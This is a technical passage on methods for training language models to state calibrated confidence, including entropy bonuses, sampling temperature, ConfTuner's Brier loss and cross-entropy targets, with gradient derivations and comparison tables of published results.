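Let H be the entropy of the confidence distribution, measured with natural logarithms, and let β be the weight of an entropy bonus. Adding βH to the average reward J changes the push on value i to

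π_i[(u_i − J) + β(−ln π_i − H)],

where π_i is the value's probability and u_i its expected reward. The second term is large for rare values, so the bonus favours them. But π_i still multiplies the whole expression. When a value becomes ten times rarer, −ln π_i rises by only 2.3, so the push still shrinks almost in proportion.

In the example, a β of 0.01 increases the push toward 0.3 by 13 percent and shortens the wait from 150 steps to about 137. A β of 0.1 more than doubles the push and shortens the wait to about 78. However, if β stays fixed, training ends with the model stating each value with probability proportional to exp(u_i/β), so a larger β spreads its final answers more widely. On a scale of eleven values, a model trained with a β of 0.1 would end up stating 0.3 only 19 percent of the time. With a β of 0.01, it would state 0.3 in 56 percent of cases and a value within 0.1 of it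 in 98 percent. A developer could start with a large bonus and reduce it during training, as with random replacement.

The program can calculate the entropy directly from the model's probabilities, so the bonus raises the probability of stating 0.3 even in a group where every response states 0.9. But the bonus doesn't depend on correctness, so it raises the probability of 0 or 1 just as much as that of an equally rare 0.3. The model can learn which of these numbers is right only from the rewards for sampled responses.

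Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of confidence tokens during training with three reinforcement learning methods. The entropy stayed low throughout, and the number of different confidence values per question rose and fell with it. Starting from CalibSFT more than tripled the entropy and roughly doubled the number of different confidence values. But CalibSFT changes more than the entropy, so the comparison doesn't show what an entropy bonus alone would achieve.

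Most evidence on such remedies concerns reasoning tokens. *Back to Basics* (Li et al.) adjusts the advantage by the average probability of a response's tokens, so that training favours correct responses the model was less likely to write. The paper calls this probability "confidence", but the model never states it. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved an average of 43.3 percent of mathematics problems in one try, compared with 37.6 percent with GRPO. It solved 68.5 percent at least once in 32 tries, compared with 54.7 percent with GRPO, so the model had found more varied solutions.

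These results may not carry over to stated confidence. Li and colleagues compute the adjustment from the fifth of token positions where the model is least certain, because the others carry little information about the reasoning. A confidence number that the model writes with 99 percent probability would normally fall outside that fifth. The method could make the reasoning more varied but leave the stated confidence at 0.9.

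Their training also used an upper clipping limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2. With this limit, a confidence level that the model initially states with probability one in 10,000 needs at least 35 successful batches to reach a probability of one half, instead of 47.

### Sampling temperature

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a higher temperature makes rare values more frequent. In the example, a temperature of 2 increases the share of 0.3 from 1 percent to 9 percent and reduces the chance that a group of eight lacks it from 92 percent to 47 percent. A temperature of 1.2 increases the share to only 2 percent.

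Raising the temperature, unlike random replacement, keeps the model's ranking of the numbers, so the program tries plausible alternatives more often than implausible ones. This helps if the honest number is the model's second choice but hurts if it is the last. At a temperature of 2, a value with a probability of one in a million still appears only about once in a thousand responses. The program can raise the temperature only for the confidence, which leaves the reasoning intact. If it then updates the model's original probabilities without correcting for the change in temperature, it gets the same speedup and bias as unweighted replacement.

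### Responses that all look certain

Temperature is less useful when confidence means the probability of the answer itself. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, used this definition. Qwen3 models reasoned about a question and then chose an option, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe" for a content moderation prompt. The model's confidence was the probability of the word or letter it chose. Sampling one different token can change a stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, but the probability of an answer changes only if the preceding text or the model's weights change.

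The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question at a temperature of 1. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6 and 99.9 percent of the responses gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning could not improve calibration because there were no calibrated responses to reinforce.

This closely parallels the shortage of low stated confidences, but the conclusion is too strong. In the least extreme case, about three in 64 responses fell below 0.99, and the proportion above one cut-off doesn't show how far below it the rest fell. More importantly, the reward in these runs depended only on correctness, so it would not have favoured a calibrated response over an overconfident one even if the model had produced plenty of both.

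A second experiment explains the high probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model changed its choice in 92 to 100 percent of cases and was still almost certain of the new one. The final token seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, however unsure the model is about the question. Stated confidence might depend on the preceding text in a similar way, but the experiment did not test this.

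Their remedy excludes the final token from the reinforcement learning update and trains its probabilities directly with a separate cross-entropy loss. The target is certainty in the chosen option if the response was correct, and equal probability on every option if it was wrong. This training doesn't require the model to first sample a response with a moderate probability.

| Model and test | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with added loss | ECE, GRPO | ECE, with added loss |
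|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA | 73.7% | 73.7% | 0.244 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 83.8% | 82.4% | 0.148 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, OpenAI Moderation | 87.8% | 88.6% | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenAI Moderation | 88.8% | 88.5% | 0.107 | 0.071 |

Some overconfidence is built into the targets. If a model is right with probability p and cannot tell which of its responses are wrong, the average target for its chosen option is p + (1 − p)/m, where m is the number of options. With two options and a 70 percent chance of being right, that is 0.85. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the even spread because a lower target could make the final token contradict the reasoning.

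### A Brier loss over every confidence value

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the probabilities of stated confidences without sampling any. The model answers a question, and the program reads the probability q_i of each confidence i on a scale from 0 to N. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

L = Σ_i q_i(y − i/N)².

L is the average squared error the model would make if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. Because L is linear in the probabilities, its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on one number. Li and colleagues prove that this is the number closest to the true chance of being correct.

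The softmax derivatives behind the earlier gradient formula apply here too. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so the push on value i is

−∂L/∂η_i = q_i[L − (y − i/N)²].

In the example, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.8028 and pushes 0.3 up by 0.01 × (0.8028 − 0.09) = 0.0071. A correct answer has a loss of 0.0148 and pushes it down by 0.0048. Seven in ten answers are wrong, so the average push is 0.0036, the same as in reinforcement learning with the Brier reward. The two methods have the same expected gradient for the choice of confidence. ConfTuner removes the noise from sampling that choice, so a group without a 0.3 is no longer a problem, but the push on a value is still proportional to its probability.

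Even so, the method worked well on two of three models after training on 2,000 responses to HotpotQA questions, one per question.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | Average ECE on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.439 → 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.378 → 0.287 |

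At the reported settings, each run took about 250 updates. Llama and Ministral evidently moved far down the scale despite the small push. They could pass through intermediate values, and shared weights let every question contribute to the shift. The prompt may also have helped, since one of its three worked examples gives a link to a survey as the answer to a question about planets, with a stated confidence of 0 percent. Qwen answered fewer than a third of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so its remaining error implies an average confidence of around 0.7. Either a slow move away from high values or an unsuitable learning rate would produce this result.

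Li and colleagues also trained only a linear classifier on Llama's final internal state, starting from the weights of the model's output layer. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.736, against ConfTuner's 0.738, so most of the useful information was already present just before the model wrote its confidence. Averaged across the five tests, ConfTuner did somewhat better, at 0.674 against 0.656.

PPO can provide a similar estimate as a by-product. Its value model learns to predict the reward by minimizing squared error, so when the reward is for correctness, its prediction for a finished answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues found this a strong baseline. It requires no exploration of confidence values, but the estimate comes from a second network, and the language model does not state it.

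### Cross-entropy on a target confidence

The usual loss in supervised fine-tuning does not have the small gradient. If the target is confidence k, the cross-entropy loss is −ln q_k, and the push on each logit is

1 − q_k for the target, and −q_i for every other value.

As q_k shrinks, the slope of −ln q_k grows as 1/q_k, which cancels the factor of q_k from the softmax. A linear loss such as ConfTuner's has no 1/q_k term, so the factor of q_k remains. The table compares the methods on the example, using the same step size for each.

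| Training signal | Needs a sampled 0.3 | Push toward 0.3 at 1% | Push at 0.1% | Steps to one half, from 1% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward | Yes | 0.0036 on average | 0.00036 on average | about 150 and 1,400 |
| ConfTuner's loss | No | 0.0036 | 0.00036 | about 150 and 1,400 |
| Cross-entropy with 0.3 as the target | No | 0.99 | 0.999 | 3 and 4 |

But the 0.3 has to come from somewhere, and a checker shows only whether an answer was right. If the program used 1 and 0 as the targets, the model would learn to state 1 about 30 percent of the time and 0 about 70 percent, because training with cross-entropy makes a model match how often each target occurs. If the model then picked its most probable number, it would state 0. CalibSFT gets intermediate targets by sampling many answers to each question, and Cacioli used a simpler version of this with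 ten responses per question.

In the preregistered version of that experiment, described earlier, nearly all the targets were high. Training on them lowered Gemma 3 4B's AUROC by about 0.05 (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08), which met the plan's condition for stopping. The share of answers with near-maximum confidence rose from 97.7 to 98.4 percent. Cross-entropy strongly pushes the model toward the values in the targets and lowers the probability of every value that never appears there, so uniformly high targets make low confidences even rarer.

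The exploratory version added 893 questions, most of them with very low targets, and cut that share to 49.8 percent. This matches the quick escape predicted from the gradient. But the model had answered 85 percent of the 2,000 questions correctly either every time or never, and after fine-tuning it stated 95 on 498 test questions and 5 on 494. It was right on 77 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second, so its confidences were about 17 points too extreme at both ends. When a question probably belongs with those the model never solves, 5 is the most likely target. A model that states its most probable number will then state 5 even if the calibrated figure is 22, whereas ConfTuner's loss would favour 22.

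Cacioli describes the result as compressing a ten-sample signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into a single response with an AUROC of 0.774, and puts the loss at 22.5 percent. This description makes the method look better than it is. The ten-sample signal counts correct responses, so it requires the answer key and is not available for a new question. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the model recovered about 55 percent of the possible improvement over guessing. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

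Cross-entropy moves a model away from 0.9 within a few steps but can leave it at the most common target, while the expected Brier loss moves it away slowly but leads to the calibrated value. Using cross-entropy first and a Brier objective second would combine these strengths, and CalibSFT followed by reinforcement learning does roughly this. A developer who wants to train only the confidence could use ConfTuner's loss for the second stage, so that neither stage would require sampling confidence values.
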